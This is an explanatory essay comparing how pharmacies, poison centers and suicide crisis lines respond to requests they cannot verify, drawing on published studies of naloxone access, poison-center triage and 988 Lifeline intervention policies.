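Naloxone reverses overdoses of the opioids that pharmacists hesitate to dispense, and public health agencies want pharmacies to supply it with as few questions as possible. The World Health Organization recommends distributing it to laypeople and training them to use it, according to *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*. *Naloxone availability in independent community pharmacies in Georgia, 2019* (Gilbert, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) reports that Georgia's rules aim for the "widest possible availability" among relatives, friends, coworkers and anyone else who might witness an overdose.

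The agencies argue that questions drive away more people who need naloxone than people who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 customers have no use for it. Asking everyone to explain themselves stops all 100 but embarrasses 50 of the other 900 into leaving. Asking is then worthwhile only if giving a spray to someone who has no use for it does more than half as much harm as losing a customer who might need one.

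A pharmacist would also have little to check. People who are overdosing are barely breathing and can't walk into a pharmacy, so nearly every customer wants naloxone for an emergency that may never happen.

### How naloxone works

Opioids kill mainly by slowing a person's breathing until it stops. Naloxone competes with them for the same receptors in the nervous system and quickly restores breathing. A bystander can spray it into the person's nose.

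Because naloxone blocks opioid receptors instead of activating them, it produces no high. It does almost nothing to someone who hasn't taken opioids, so it has little street value.

Naloxone still carries some risk. In people dependent on opioids, it can cause severe withdrawal, with vomiting, shivering, cramps and a racing heart, according to the US Food and Drug Administration. It also wears off sooner than some opioids, so a person who wakes up may stop breathing again and need another dose. But these risks are the same whether or not the buyer told the truth, so questioning the buyer does little to reduce them.

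### How the questions disappeared

Needle exchanges and similar programs have given naloxone to drug users since the mid-1990s. Between 1996 and 2014, they handed out 152,000 kits and recorded more than 26,000 reversed overdoses (Puzantian, 2018, *Not All Pharmacies Have Naloxone for Opioid Overdose in Stock*). Pharmacies at first needed a prescription for the individual patient to dispense it, but states then loosened that rule in several ways.

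| Change | Question the customer no longer had to answer |
|---|---|
| Third-party prescription | Are you the person who might overdose? |
| Standing order | Has a doctor approved this for you? |
| Over-the-counter sale | Are you, or is someone near you, at risk? |
| Vending machine | Anything a member of staff might ask |

A third-party prescription lets a doctor prescribe naloxone to a relative, friend or caregiver of the person at risk. Under the old rule, doctors could prescribe it only to the person at risk, who would be unconscious when it was needed.

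A standing order is a prescription written in advance for anyone who meets stated conditions. A state official who is a physician often signs it, and any pharmacist in the state can then supply naloxone under it to people at risk of an overdose or close to someone who is, as NASTAD's *Pharmacist Initiated Harm Reduction Services* (2023) explains. Most states introduced third-party prescriptions and standing orders within a few months of each other, according to *Association of Naloxone Coprescription Laws With Naloxone Prescription Dispensing*. Many also gave legal protection to people who dispense or administer naloxone.

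These arrangements left some checks in place. California let trained pharmacists supply naloxone without a doctor's prescription but required them to screen and educate each customer and, if the customer agreed, notify the customer's doctor, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *How Is Pharmacist-Dispensed Naloxone Program Working in Two Large States*. As of May 2024, 30 states and the District of Columbia limited their standing orders and similar arrangements to pharmacies, and only ten extended them to community organizations, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Characteristics of Statewide Naloxone Distribution Mechanisms Update* (2024).

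Removing the need to see a doctor seems to have mattered most. RAND's *Which Naloxone Distribution Policies Matter for Pharmacies and Potential Recipients?* summarizes a study of pharmacy purchases from 2010 to 2018. Laws that still required a personal prescription had no significant effect on purchases. Laws that let pharmacists supply anyone who met set criteria raised purchases by 162% in the first year, and laws that let pharmacists prescribe naloxone themselves raised them by 397%.

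In March 2023 the FDA approved a naloxone nasal spray for sale without a prescription in places such as pharmacies, grocery stores and gas stations. The manufacturer had to show that consumers could use the spray correctly without a professional's help. Pharmacies couldn't buy the over-the-counter version until that September, according to *Naloxone Availability and Cost After Transition to an Over-the-Counter Product*.

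Some health departments and charities also stock naloxone in vending machines, often free of charge. In New Jersey, anyone aged 14 or over can get a free kit from a participating pharmacy without giving a name or a reason, under a program announced in January 2023 (State of New Jersey, 2023). The main limit is one two-dose kit per visit.

### Pharmacies that kept asking

Many pharmacies kept refusing customers after the law changed. In early 2018, two years after California's rule took effect, Talia Puzantian and J. J. Gasper had interviewers pose as customers and phone 1,147 of the state's pharmacies. According to *Access to Pharmacy-Provided Naloxone Remains a Challenge* in Psychiatric News, only 23.5% would supply naloxone without a doctor's prescription, and about half of those had the nasal spray in stock. A caller therefore had about a 12% chance of getting the spray that day.

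Some staff wrongly told the callers that naloxone was a controlled drug. Others said they would give it only to someone who came in while overdosing, a condition almost no customer could meet.

Test callers in other states had similar trouble. Nguyen, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *Availability of Naloxone at Rural Georgia Pharmacies, 2019*, asked 259 pharmacists whether a customer needed a prescription for naloxone, and 47.5% wrongly said yes. Gilbert and colleagues found that about half of Georgia's independent pharmacies with naloxone in stock still asked for a prescription, so a lack of stock doesn't explain these answers.

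The Illinois results are more surprising because pharmacies there had to register before using the standing order. Test callers reached 886 registered pharmacies in 2019. Of these, 659 had naloxone in stock, but only 472 would sell it without a prescription, according to *Accessibility of Naloxone in Pharmacies Registered Under the Illinois Standing Order*.

Five years after Mississippi passed its naloxone law, Gravlee, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) classed 41% of 591 pharmacies there as unwilling to dispense naloxone under the state's standing order (*Naloxone Accessibility Under the State Standing Order Across Mississippi*). They counted a pharmacy as unwilling if it imposed any extra requirement, and some staff may have confused naloxone with Suboxone, a controlled drug with a similar-sounding name.

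Rapaport describes a survey of 120 pharmacists in the ten states with the most opioid deaths, in which nearly half wrongly thought they could supply naloxone only to adults.

There seems to be no good study of how often pharmacies ask naloxone customers for identification, but there is one on syringes. For *Over-the-Counter Naloxone and Nonprescription Syringe Availability in Community Pharmacies* (2025), Loera, Lines and colleagues sent student pharmacists to all 125 community pharmacies in Austin, Texas, in early 2024. The students checked the shelves for naloxone and then asked to buy ten syringes. Staff at 92% of the pharmacies asked them questions, such as why they needed the syringes or whether they had identification. Of the 52 pharmacies that refused to sell syringes, 46 wanted proof of a prescription for an injectable medicine such as insulin.

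Some pharmacists refuse to supply naloxone because they don't know the law, and California responded with free online training. Others probably refuse because they disapprove. In a West Virginia survey that Psychiatric News cites, 38% of pharmacists thought that over-the-counter sales would increase overdoses. Pharmacists who routinely look for red flags in opioid prescriptions may also find it hard to treat a request for naloxone differently.

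### Access and price since 2023

Over-the-counter approval has helped, but it has not put naloxone in every pharmacy. *Availability of Naloxone in Retail Pharmacies Following Introduction of Over-the-Counter Status* (Eldridge, Kline and colleagues, 2026) reports test calls to 1,108 US pharmacies between January and April 2024, and estimates that 61.4% of pharmacies could supply naloxone that day without a prescription. About 20% of pharmacies with same-day stock said the caller needed a prescription. Some of these pharmacies may have had only a version that the FDA had not approved for over-the-counter sale.

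About 58% of pharmacies with same-day stock kept naloxone at the pharmacy counter, so customers still had to ask for it. People who fear being judged for asking face much the same obstacle as before. Pharmacies have a reason to keep it there, since a box costs about $50 and is easy to steal. In Austin, half of the pharmacies with shelf space for naloxone had added alarms, locked boxes or other theft protection.

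The average price of naloxone in North Carolina fell from $98 in early 2023 to $56 in January 2025, according to Drug Topics' *Naloxone Access Continuously Improves as Gaps Persist in Pharmacy* (2026). Independent pharmacies charged about $14 more than chains and were less likely to have it ready the same day.

For many customers, the price is now a bigger obstacle than any question. It discourages people who have no good reason to want naloxone, but it also keeps naloxone from people who need it and are short of money.

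### Does easy access encourage riskier drug use?

The main objection is that people may take more opioids, or stronger ones, if they expect someone to revive them. Economists call this moral hazard. R Street Institute's *Reviewed Work* compares it to drivers taking more chances in snow when they have all-wheel drive.

The best-known evidence comes from the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee. Because states broadened access to naloxone at different times, the two could compare changes in states that had passed a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018) found that the laws led to more opioid-related emergency room visits and thefts, with no overall fall in deaths. It estimated that opioid deaths in the Midwest rose by 14%. The journal version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*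 (2022), again reports more visits and thefts and no measurable net reduction in deaths.

Doleac and Mukherjee suggest that each use of opioids became less dangerous but people used them more often, and that these two effects canceled out. For example, if naloxone made each overdose 10% less likely to kill, overdoses would have to rise by about 11% (1/0.9) to keep deaths level. Doleac and Mukherjee considered the cost of the extra property crime small, according to Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard*.

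The rise in emergency room visits is weak evidence of riskier drug use. Naloxone lets friends revive people who would otherwise have died at home, and those people may then go to the hospital. Puzantian says that having naloxone also makes people more likely to call 911. Both effects would increase visits even if nobody took more drugs.

The timing of the laws also makes their effects hard to isolate. Fentanyl, a very potent opioid, was spreading through the illegal supply in these years and reached some regions before others. States may have passed naloxone laws because deaths were already rising. The 2018 paper found suggestive evidence that broader access increased fentanyl use, but dealers' decisions about what to sell could produce the same pattern.

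The study also measured the effects of laws, and the test calls show how little a law could change in pharmacies. If three-quarters of California's pharmacies wouldn't supply naloxone two years after the rule took effect, the rule can hardly have made many drug users feel safer. Studies that reached the opposite conclusion have the same weakness.

*With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) linked naloxone laws to 9–10% fewer opioid deaths. States that adopted the laws before 2011 seem to account for the fall, so other states may not have seen the same drop. In their working paper, Rees and colleagues found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

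RAND's *Allowing Pharmacists to Directly Dispense Opioid Antidote Can Sharply Cut Opioid* (2019) reports a much larger effect. Where laws let pharmacists dispense naloxone directly, fatal overdoses fell by 27% in the second year and 34% in later years, while weaker laws did little. It makes sense that the stronger laws did more, but a fall this large is hard to believe when so many pharmacies were refusing customers. The specialists in *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* expected pharmacy distribution to reduce deaths only modestly.

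Studies that follow individuals test the objection more directly. *Naloxone Co-Dispensing with Opioids* (Binswanger, Rinehart and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial in which pharmacies offered naloxone with opioid prescriptions. More patients received it, and the offer did not encourage risky behavior. People who use illegal fentanyl might react differently from these prescription patients.

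The review *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* found no clear evidence of riskier use among heroin users with access to naloxone, and suggests that fear of withdrawal is one reason. The ten emergency patients interviewed for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd* described using opioids more cautiously when naloxone was around because they dreaded its effects. Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but they explain why naloxone may not feel like a safety net to the person who receives it.

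A large rise in risky use therefore looks unlikely, although a small one is hard to rule out. Even if Doleac and Mukherjee are right, questioning customers would not help much, because moral hazard concerns people who really are at risk of an overdose. They could answer truthfully and still get the spray.

### Harm in a liar's hands

The case for supplying naloxone freely rests on how little harm it could do if the person requesting it lied. The nasal spray has almost no effect on most people, and the worst likely outcome is that it expires unused.

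The threshold is then very low, even though most sprays never save anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 sprays supplied to genuine customers saves a life, and that we value a life at $5 million, so *M* is $5,000. If a spray supplied to a liar wastes $50, the threshold is 50/5,050, or about 1%. Free supply therefore makes sense even if nearly every customer is lying.

Because the test concerns the product, a health department can apply it once for all customers, without estimating how many are honest. The answer can change if supplies run short, since a wasted kit may then leave someone else without one. This raises *F* and is a good reason for a limit such as New Jersey's one kit per visit.

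Oxycodone clearly fails the test. Syringes are a harder case because the harm depends on what a lying customer would do without them. Someone who falsely claims to have diabetes to buy syringes may well inject drugs with them. But if the pharmacist refuses, that person is probably more likely to reuse an old needle than to stop injecting, so selling the syringes may do less harm.

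## Poison centers that answer some questions and decline others

A poison specialist can answer part of a caller's request and decline the rest, whereas a pharmacist either hands over a naloxone spray or doesn't. Specialists provisionally accept the caller's account and ask enough questions to identify the danger. They then address the medical need, which may differ from what the caller asked about. For example, a father may ask how to make his daughter vomit, but he first needs to know whether she is in danger, and with some substances vomiting would make things worse.

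Poison centers mostly handle exposure calls, in which someone has already come into contact with a substance that might harm them. According to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*, US centers handled 2,092,689 human exposures that year, about seven for every information-only call. Two-thirds of the exposed people stayed where they were and needed no medical intervention. About one exposure in eight (258,441) involved suspected self-harm.

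Even that last figure depends on what callers say. The suspected suicide attempts in Florida's records are callers' reports rather than specialists' findings, according to *Poisonings with Suicidal Intent Aged 0–21 Years Reported to Poison Centers 2003–12*.

### A toddler and a bottle of stain remover

Stars and Stripes describes a mother who phoned the California Poison Control System because her toddler had drunk an unknown amount of stain remover. The girl was acting normally, apart from a disgusted look. The operator explained that most stain removers are detergents and usually cause mild effects, such as an upset stomach or brief vomiting. The usual remedy was to wash out the child's mouth and give her water or juice.

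Specialists normally ask several questions before giving an answer like that, and Maryland Poison Center's *Why So Many Questions?* explains why. They want the exact name of the product, because two stain removers can contain different chemicals, and they may ask the caller to read the ingredients from the label. They ask how much the child swallowed and what she weighs, since an amount that is trivial for an adult may not be for a toddler. They ask when it happened because some poisons act slowly, and a child who looks well after ten minutes may not be ill yet.

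They also ask about symptoms, how the exposure happened and whether the product was in its original container. If someone had poured the stain remover into an old juice bottle, the mother might be wrong about what her daughter drank.

Specialists take a phone number in case the line drops. WHO's *Guidelines for establishing a poison centre* (2020) includes a model call procedure in which staff explain this to members of the public who are reluctant to give one.

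The specialist has to assess the caller too. Marsha Ford, who directed North Carolina's poison center from 1997 to 2014, says in *Dr. Marsha Ford on Poison Centers and Coordinating Crisis Care* that specialists try to gauge whether a parent can manage the problem at home. They ask how far away the nearest emergency room is and whether the family has transportation. If the child stays at home, they make at least one follow-up call.

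A child who seems fine after swallowing something may still be in danger. Ford recalled a three-year-old who had swallowed a small amount of a pain-relief product and seemed fine to the mother. The center recognized that the child could die within hours and told the mother to call 911. Neither the ambulance crew nor the emergency physician understood the danger at first, so Ford intervened and had the child moved to a larger hospital for dialysis, and the child survived. The mother's description was accurate as far as it went, but interpreting it required a toxicologist.

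### Working from the largest possible amount

Callers often don't know how much a child has swallowed, so a cautious specialist calculates from the most that could be missing. If a new bottle held 100 ml and 70 ml is left, the child drank at most 30 ml, and probably much less, because some of it spilled. If 30 ml of that product would be harmless, she can stay at home, whatever the real amount was. If 30 ml could be dangerous, the specialist sends her to a hospital, even though she may have had only a sip.

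This replaces a fact nobody can check with a limit the parent can read off the bottle. It also causes overtriage, but less than one might expect, because many household products are harmless even in the largest amount a toddler is likely to drink.

A reporter for UCSF Magazine listened to a harder call in California. A father said his three-year-old son had eaten some prescription tablets, but he could estimate only the maximum number. He didn't know their strength or when the boy had taken them, so he added his wife to the call, and she knew both. The specialist calculated the dose using the boy's estimated weight, judged it likely to be poisonous, and told the parents to take him to the emergency department.

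For the most dangerous substances, an Oregon Poison Center policy (2022) requires the specialist to call the physician toxicologist on duty immediately. The policy lists these substances, and its flowchart treats a "possible exposure" the same as a known one.

### Why intentional cases go to a hospital

A toddler can drink no more than was in the bottle she found, but specialists can't rely on such a limit if someone took the substance on purpose. An adult who planned an overdose may have bought a second packet or taken another drug as well, and UCSF Magazine reports that toxicologists know suicidal people sometimes lie about how many pills they have taken.

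Accidents and intentional cases therefore follow different rules. Bruce Ruck of New Jersey's poison center told VICE that "the suicidal patients" all "have to go in". US guidelines for a common cough suppressant also refer everyone with suicidal intent to an emergency department, along with anyone who took the drug to get high or may have been poisoned deliberately. For other patients, the decision depends on their symptoms and how much they took. The guidelines grade the evidence for the rule on intent as D, one step below the C for the rule on symptoms.

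Although that grade is weak, outcomes support the rule. According to the National Capital Poison Center, 7.6% of intentional exposures in 2024 ended in death or major effects, compared with 0.3% of unintentional ones. The hospital can also test the patient's blood, so doctors don't have to depend on the patient's word. A suicidal person who took a harmless amount still needs help, because they may try again.

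Often nobody tells the specialist what the patient intended. In another call in the UCSF Magazine article, a woman said that her 15-year-old sister had taken more of her antidepressant than usual. The specialist asked whether it was on purpose, and the woman wouldn't give a clear answer. The specialist sent them to the hospital. The girl's age was also evidence of intent, since 60.2% of exposures among people aged 13 to 19 in 2024 were intentional, compared with almost none among children under six.

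### How accurate are callers' accounts?

Nobody seems to have compared what poison-center callers say with laboratory results. The closest studies, of drug users in hospitals, suggest that patients leave a lot out.

*Accuracy of Patient‐Reported Exposure to New Psychoactive Substances and Other Illicit Drugs* covers 2,044 visits to Australian emergency departments. The patient's account fully matched the laboratory's findings in only 293 of them (14.3%). Patients reported taking a newer synthetic drug in 28.6% of the cases where tests found one, and they rarely reported one that the tests did not find. In *Recreational Drug Overdose*, a German study, patients typically named one class of drug and the laboratory found three.

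*Demographic and clinical profiles of drug-induced psychosis*, also from Germany, reports more encouraging results. For opiates, stimulants, cannabis, alcohol and newer synthetic drugs, more than 87% of patients who tested positive had said they used the substance. Sedatives were the exception, as only 38 of 118 users (32.2%) mentioned them.

These results conflict less than they appear to. A full match requires the patient to report every drug correctly. If omissions were independent, someone who took five drugs and had a 90% chance of mentioning each would give a complete list 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Drug users also may not know what they took. California toxicologists tested one man's supposed anti-anxiety pills and found fentanyl.

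A mother reading the label on a bottle of stain remover has a much easier task, so these figures probably understate how reliable most calls about children are. They are more relevant to intentional overdoses, where a specialist should treat the caller's list as a minimum and ask what else the patient might have taken.

### Dose questions when nobody has taken anything

Information calls used to make up far more of the work. The *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* lists 806,347 of them to US centers that year, which is nearly three times the 2024 total. About half the callers wanted to identify a pill. Of those pills, 58.6% were drugs with known potential for abuse, though the centers didn't know whether the callers meant to abuse them. Another 113,378 calls were requests for drug information, including dosage.

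Poison centers differ in how they handle ordinary dose questions. Under WHO's model procedure, staff should refer questions about doses for people who aren't poisoned to a more suitable service, such as a pharmacist. They should not give the general public detailed clinical information, but they may describe symptoms of poisoning and give first-aid advice.

Specialists do not tell callers how much of a drug would kill them. Raymond Ho, who manages the San Francisco office of California's service, told Stars and Stripes that suicidal patients call to ask this. "Of course, we don't give that information out," he said. Centers do not seem to have published policies on this question.

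Ho was describing callers who reveal their purpose. A caller who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and says nobody has taken any, is harder to handle. The specialist's best first step is to ask why the caller wants to know, who would take the drug and whether anyone already has. The answers may be false, but the specialist can give each likely kind of caller a useful reply without naming a lethal dose.

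| Who may be asking | What would help |
|---|---|
| A patient who wants to take another tablet | The maximum dose on the label and how long to wait |
| A parent deciding where to keep the bottle | Advice to lock it away, and the number to call after an accident |
| Someone who has already taken too much and is embarrassed | Questions about amount, time and symptoms, then advice on where to go |
| Someone thinking of suicide | A direct question about it, and a connection to crisis or emergency help |

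A partial answer works well because the specialist can apply the threshold rule to the lethal amount alone instead of to the whole reply. Suppose revealing that amount gives 0.1 units of benefit to an honest caller who has already heard the safe dose, but does 100 units of harm if the caller is suicidal. The specialist should then reveal it only if more than 99.9% (100/100.1) sure that the caller is honest. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any values that far apart. The safe dose is printed on the packet, so the specialist can give it to nearly anyone.

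Poison centers that decline some questions turn away some honest callers, such as a novelist or a student writing an essay. Refusing them does little harm because they can usually wait and look elsewhere.

A stronger objection is that a suicidal caller can look elsewhere too. Ruck's colleague Richard Casas complained to VICE that the internet gives teenagers information they shouldn't have. If the figure is easy to find, withholding it prevents fewer deaths. But a refusal may still delay someone in a crisis, and the call gives the specialist a chance to find out whether the caller has already taken something. The specialist can do that only if the caller stays on the line, so a curt refusal could be worse than asking why they want to know. Nobody appears to have measured what these callers do after a refusal.

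### Callers who say they are professionals

Poison centers tell health professionals more than they tell the public. Under WHO's model procedure, staff tell medical callers which signs and symptoms to expect, how soon they may appear, which tests to run and when to use an antidote. About 24% of US cases in 2024 came from health care facilities, according to America's Poison Centers.

An impostor could therefore learn more by claiming to be a nurse. Under the model procedure, staff establish whether the caller is a medical professional, and professionals especially should leave a contact number, but the procedure describes no way to check the claim. The harm is limited because most of the extra information is about treating a patient. The United Kingdom's system is stricter, and its national poisons service does not take calls directly from the public.

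### Callers who refuse to go

Specialists usually can't make anyone go to a hospital. Casas told VICE that some parents insist they can treat a child themselves, or say a relative with nursing training thinks the hospital is unnecessary. The specialist explains the danger and the reasons for the advice, but the parents decide.

If a caller refuses the specialist's advice and this could put the patient's health at significant risk, the Oregon Poison Center's policy requires the specialist to notify the physician toxicologist, who may be able to persuade the caller. The specialist must also involve the physician before requesting a welfare check, a visit to the home to find out what is happening. This means a second person reviews the case before the center overrides a caller based on a phone call.

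Ruck said his center would send a rescue squad if staff believed someone was in danger, the person refused to go, and they could get an address from the caller or by looking up the phone number. He said such cases were rare, and there seem to be no published national figures.

### webPOISONCONTROL

webPOISONCONTROL, a free automated website and app sponsored by the National Capital Poison Center, has applied much of this approach since the end of 2014. No specialist takes part in an ordinary case. The service handled more than 157,000 cases in 2025, according to the center's *Facts*.

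The user enters the product's name, scans its barcode or types in the markings on a pill. The tool then asks for the amount, the time since the exposure, any symptoms, and the patient's age and weight. It recommends staying at home, going to an emergency room or calling a poison center. Users who can stay at home also learn which symptoms to expect and which should prompt a call or a hospital visit.

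The developers left the hardest cases to people. The tool is only for unintentional exposures to a single substance. It excludes pregnant women, babies under six months and people older than 79. ACEP Now (2019) also lists patients with serious underlying illnesses among the exclusions. Users who admit suicidal intent get an automatic message telling them to call poison control. Toxicologists audit cases daily and update the algorithms. These audits can reveal bad rules, but they can't detect whether a user lied.

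An evaluation of 9,256 cases, published in 2016, found that the tool recommended staying at home in 73.3%, calling a poison center in 24.5% and going to an emergency department in 2.1%. Three-quarters of the patients were children under six. The home cases with follow-up included no reported deaths or major effects, and 82.3% of those patients had no effects.

But the automated follow-up covered only 31.2% of the patients who could stay at home, or about 2,100 people. Even with no serious outcomes in a group that size, the true rate of serious outcomes could be as high as about one in 700. This assumes that the other 4,700 or so patients fared no worse. They may have, since a parent whose child ended up in the hospital may not have answered an automated message.

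In *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call* (2026), Chary, Reid and Litovitz tested webPOISONCONTROL against a poison center's advice. They entered the details of 800 uncomplicated cases from one center into webPOISONCONTROL and into PoisonHelp, a simpler online tool that does not ask for the amount of the substance or the patient's weight.

| Recommendation | Poison center | webPOISONCONTROL | PoisonHelp |
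|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 740 | 499 | 138 |
| Go to an emergency department | 60 | 14 | 0 |
| Call a poison center | – | 287 | 662 |

Chary and colleagues rate the agreement between webPOISONCONTROL and the center only "fair", mainly because the tool so often directed users to call. When it chose between home and hospital, it matched the center in 501 of 513 cases (98%). The comparison with PoisonHelp suggests why specialists ask so many questions. Without the amount or the patient's weight, a cautious tool can rarely rule out danger, so it has to refer most users to a person.

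Of the 60 patients the center sent to a hospital, webPOISONCONTROL recommended the hospital for five, a call for 52 and staying at home for three. Chary and colleagues thought the center had sent two of those three to the hospital unnecessarily. The tool therefore seems safe for simple accidents when the information entered is correct. But toxicologists entered the data in this study, and a frightened parent may pick the wrong product or mistype the amount. Also, the study's contact address is at the center that sponsors the tool.

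The study provides little evidence about dishonest users because it excluded 135 self-harm cases. A user who hides suicidal intent gets one of the three recommendations and a list of symptoms, just as a worried parent does. The tool also accepts practice cases, so people can use it when nobody has swallowed anything. The user may learn whether toxicologists would want a doctor to see the patient, but the tool does not state the lethal dose.

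The greater danger is to someone who has already taken an overdose and conceals it. If they understate the amount, the tool may advise them to stay at home when they need treatment. If they enter the amount correctly, the tool can still assess how serious the poisoning is, but nobody asks whether they are safe. The third patient whom the tool would have kept at home, for example, had been sent to the hospital by the poison center for a psychiatric evaluation.

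## Crisis lines that persuade first and override last

Crisis counselors rely mostly on persuasion, but crisis lines disagree about what to do when it fails. In the United States, the 988 Lifeline requires counselors to send emergency responders to a person at imminent risk of suicide who won't agree to any other way of staying safe. Imminent risk means the counselor believes the person is likely to attempt suicide very soon.

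Trans Lifeline, a US peer-support line run by and for transgender people, rejects any intervention the caller has not agreed to. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that every center in the 988 network follows practices that compromise callers' safety, privacy and autonomy.

Samaritans, the British charity, has traditionally been closer to Trans Lifeline. Its volunteers listen in confidence and generally leave decisions about getting help to the caller, unless the caller can no longer make them. Two Samaritans centers in the US network at first resisted the rule requiring intervention but later adopted it, according to Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry.

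Counselors can't see the caller, so they may underestimate or overestimate the risk. A caller who says she feels better may only want to get off the phone, and one who describes a detailed plan may have had it for years without acting on it.

### How a 988 conversation escalates

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counselors to ask about suicide in every call, text and chat. They ask whether the person has had suicidal thoughts in the last few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. The accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages. Unlike dispatchers, counselors may phrase these questions in their own words.

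If the person has already done something that could kill them, the counselor treats it as an attempt in progress, and the person may need an ambulance more urgently than a conversation.

If the person reports only thoughts, the counselor assesses their desire to die, intent to act, capability to carry it out, and "buffers" such as close relationships. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) explains how these factors combine. Desire alone is fairly common among callers and does not signal imminent risk. If desire comes with either intent or capability, buffers may determine whether the risk is imminent. If desire, intent and capability are all present, buffers may make no difference.

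This is a sensible way to organize a conversation, but nobody seems to have shown that it predicts who will attempt suicide in the next few hours. In 2016, Gould and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, Drapeau (2024) still found no research on whether the factors predict short-term risk.

Counselors who judge that the risk is imminent must first try what the policy calls active engagement, building enough trust that the person helps to keep themselves safe. They look for the least invasive plan that will work. The person might agree to go to a clinic, have a friend stay the night, or see a mobile crisis team, whose mental health workers come to them.

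A supervisor, not a peer, must be available at all hours to advise on difficult cases. Ideally, counselors get a supervisor's approval before requesting emergency services, but the policy doesn't require it. Local practice may be looser. Under Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, counselors consult a supervisor about imminent risk "if available".

The final step is involuntary emergency intervention, in which the counselor sends responders to someone who has not consented. Under the policy, counselors must take this step if persuasion has failed and the person is unable or unwilling to act to stay safe, or if an attempt is already in progress. They may not take it otherwise.

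The center then has to confirm that responders reached the person. A supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether a less invasive approach could have worked. This makes the counselor accountable, but only to people at the same center, and the review form has no place for an account from the person the responders were sent to.

### What has changed since 2011

The duty to intervene began as a response to missed emergencies. In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on calls to an earlier US crisis network, and 33 of the callers were in the middle of a suicide attempt. According to Gould and colleagues, the centers were known to have sent emergency services to six of them, and another eight callers changed their minds. The other 19 calls ended without the danger visibly decreasing.

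The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded with what it calls its 2011 policy, set out in *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010). The policy required centers to take every measure necessary to keep a caller at imminent risk safe, including "active rescue", its term for sending help without the caller's consent. It already described involuntary methods as a last resort, except during an attempt in progress.

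If their own reports are accurate, counselors now send emergency services far more often when an attempt is in progress. They did so in 76.8% of such cases in the calls that Gould and colleagues studied in 2012, compared with six of 33 in the calls that Mishara's team studied. Some of the increase may come from the change in method, because Mishara's team listened to the calls, whereas the counselors in 2012 filled in a questionnaire about calls they had handled themselves.

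In 2020 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's standards committee reopened the policy because of concerns about police involvement and the term "active rescue" (*STPC Conference Call Summary*, 2020). The next version, *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), dropped the term. It also combined the rules on risk assessment and intervention, extended them to texts and chats, and required centers to look for local alternatives to 911. Supervisors now had to review every request for emergency services, which the earlier policy had only recommended.

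The 2024 revision made smaller changes. If a center sends a mobile crisis team without consent, or to someone still at imminent risk, it must now confirm that the team made contact. The guide, updated in 2025, also prompts reviewers to check whether the counselor asked about a psychiatric advance directive, in which a person sets out the treatment they would want in a crisis.

Neither revision removed the duty to override a caller when everything else fails. Emily Krebs, who studies suicide at Fordham University, welcomed the attention to alternatives but told Mad in America that hotlines remain unsafe as long as they can lead to involuntary hospitalization. The 2024 policy was due for review in May 2026, but there seems to be no newer version.

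### How often responders come without consent

Drapeau, who directs research at the nonprofit that runs the 988 network, published figures from 38 centers that answered 336,894 calls in the year to September 2021, before the 988 number launched.

| | Calls | Share of all calls | Share of imminent-risk calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller at imminent risk | 10,665 | 3.2% | 100% |
| Responders sent with consent | 2,705 | 0.8% | 25.4% |
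| Responders sent without consent | 2,258 | 0.7% | 21.2% |
| Responders sent but could not find the person | 607 | 0.2% | 5.7% |

Public discussion usually relies on the share of all calls that lead to involuntary intervention. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police*, for example, reports that this happens to about 1% of callers. That figure is fair reassurance for someone who wants to talk about a divorce, but the last column is more relevant to someone who is close to suicide and wondering how much to admit. It suggests that about one in five such callers had responders sent without their consent.

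Even that column is approximate. Centers counted dispatches separately from imminent-risk calls, so some dispatches may have involved callers not recorded as being at imminent risk.

Gould and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 132 counselors at eight centers to report on each imminent-risk call they took, 491 in all. Counselors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation on 24.6% of the calls and with it on 19.1%. On 39.1%, they judged that the conversation had reduced the risk enough to make emergency services unnecessary. Persuasion therefore often seems to work, although the 39.1% figure is based only on the counselors' own judgment.

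Consent is harder to get when a worried friend or relative makes the call. In Drapeau's figures for those calls, centers sent responders without consent in 20.5% of imminent-risk cases and with consent in 13.9%. The guide suggests bringing the person at risk into a three-way call so the counselor can assess them directly.

Crisis centers have differed widely in how often they send responders. In a 2007 sample of four centers, one sent emergency services on 44 of 9,707 calls (0.5%) and another on 280 of 3,283 (8.5%). The second center may have had more callers in acute danger or fewer mobile crisis teams, but it is hard to believe that its callers were almost 19 times as likely to need an ambulance or the police.

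The vague definition is probably part of the explanation. "A very short time" could mean an hour or a weekend, and the policy doesn't say how likely an attempt must be. Drapeau cites an article by Simon arguing that the word "imminence" casts "a spell of certitude where none exists", because suicidal feelings can change from minute to minute. Two crisis counselors could hear the same story and reasonably disagree about whether to send the police, whereas two call-takers using a dispatch protocol should reach the same code from the same answers.

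The data have other gaps, since centers chose whether to take part and some skipped months. They also recorded 46,090 calls in which they had reduced the risk of suicide enough to avoid an emergency response. That is more than four times the number of imminent-risk calls, so the centers were clearly not all using the same categories.

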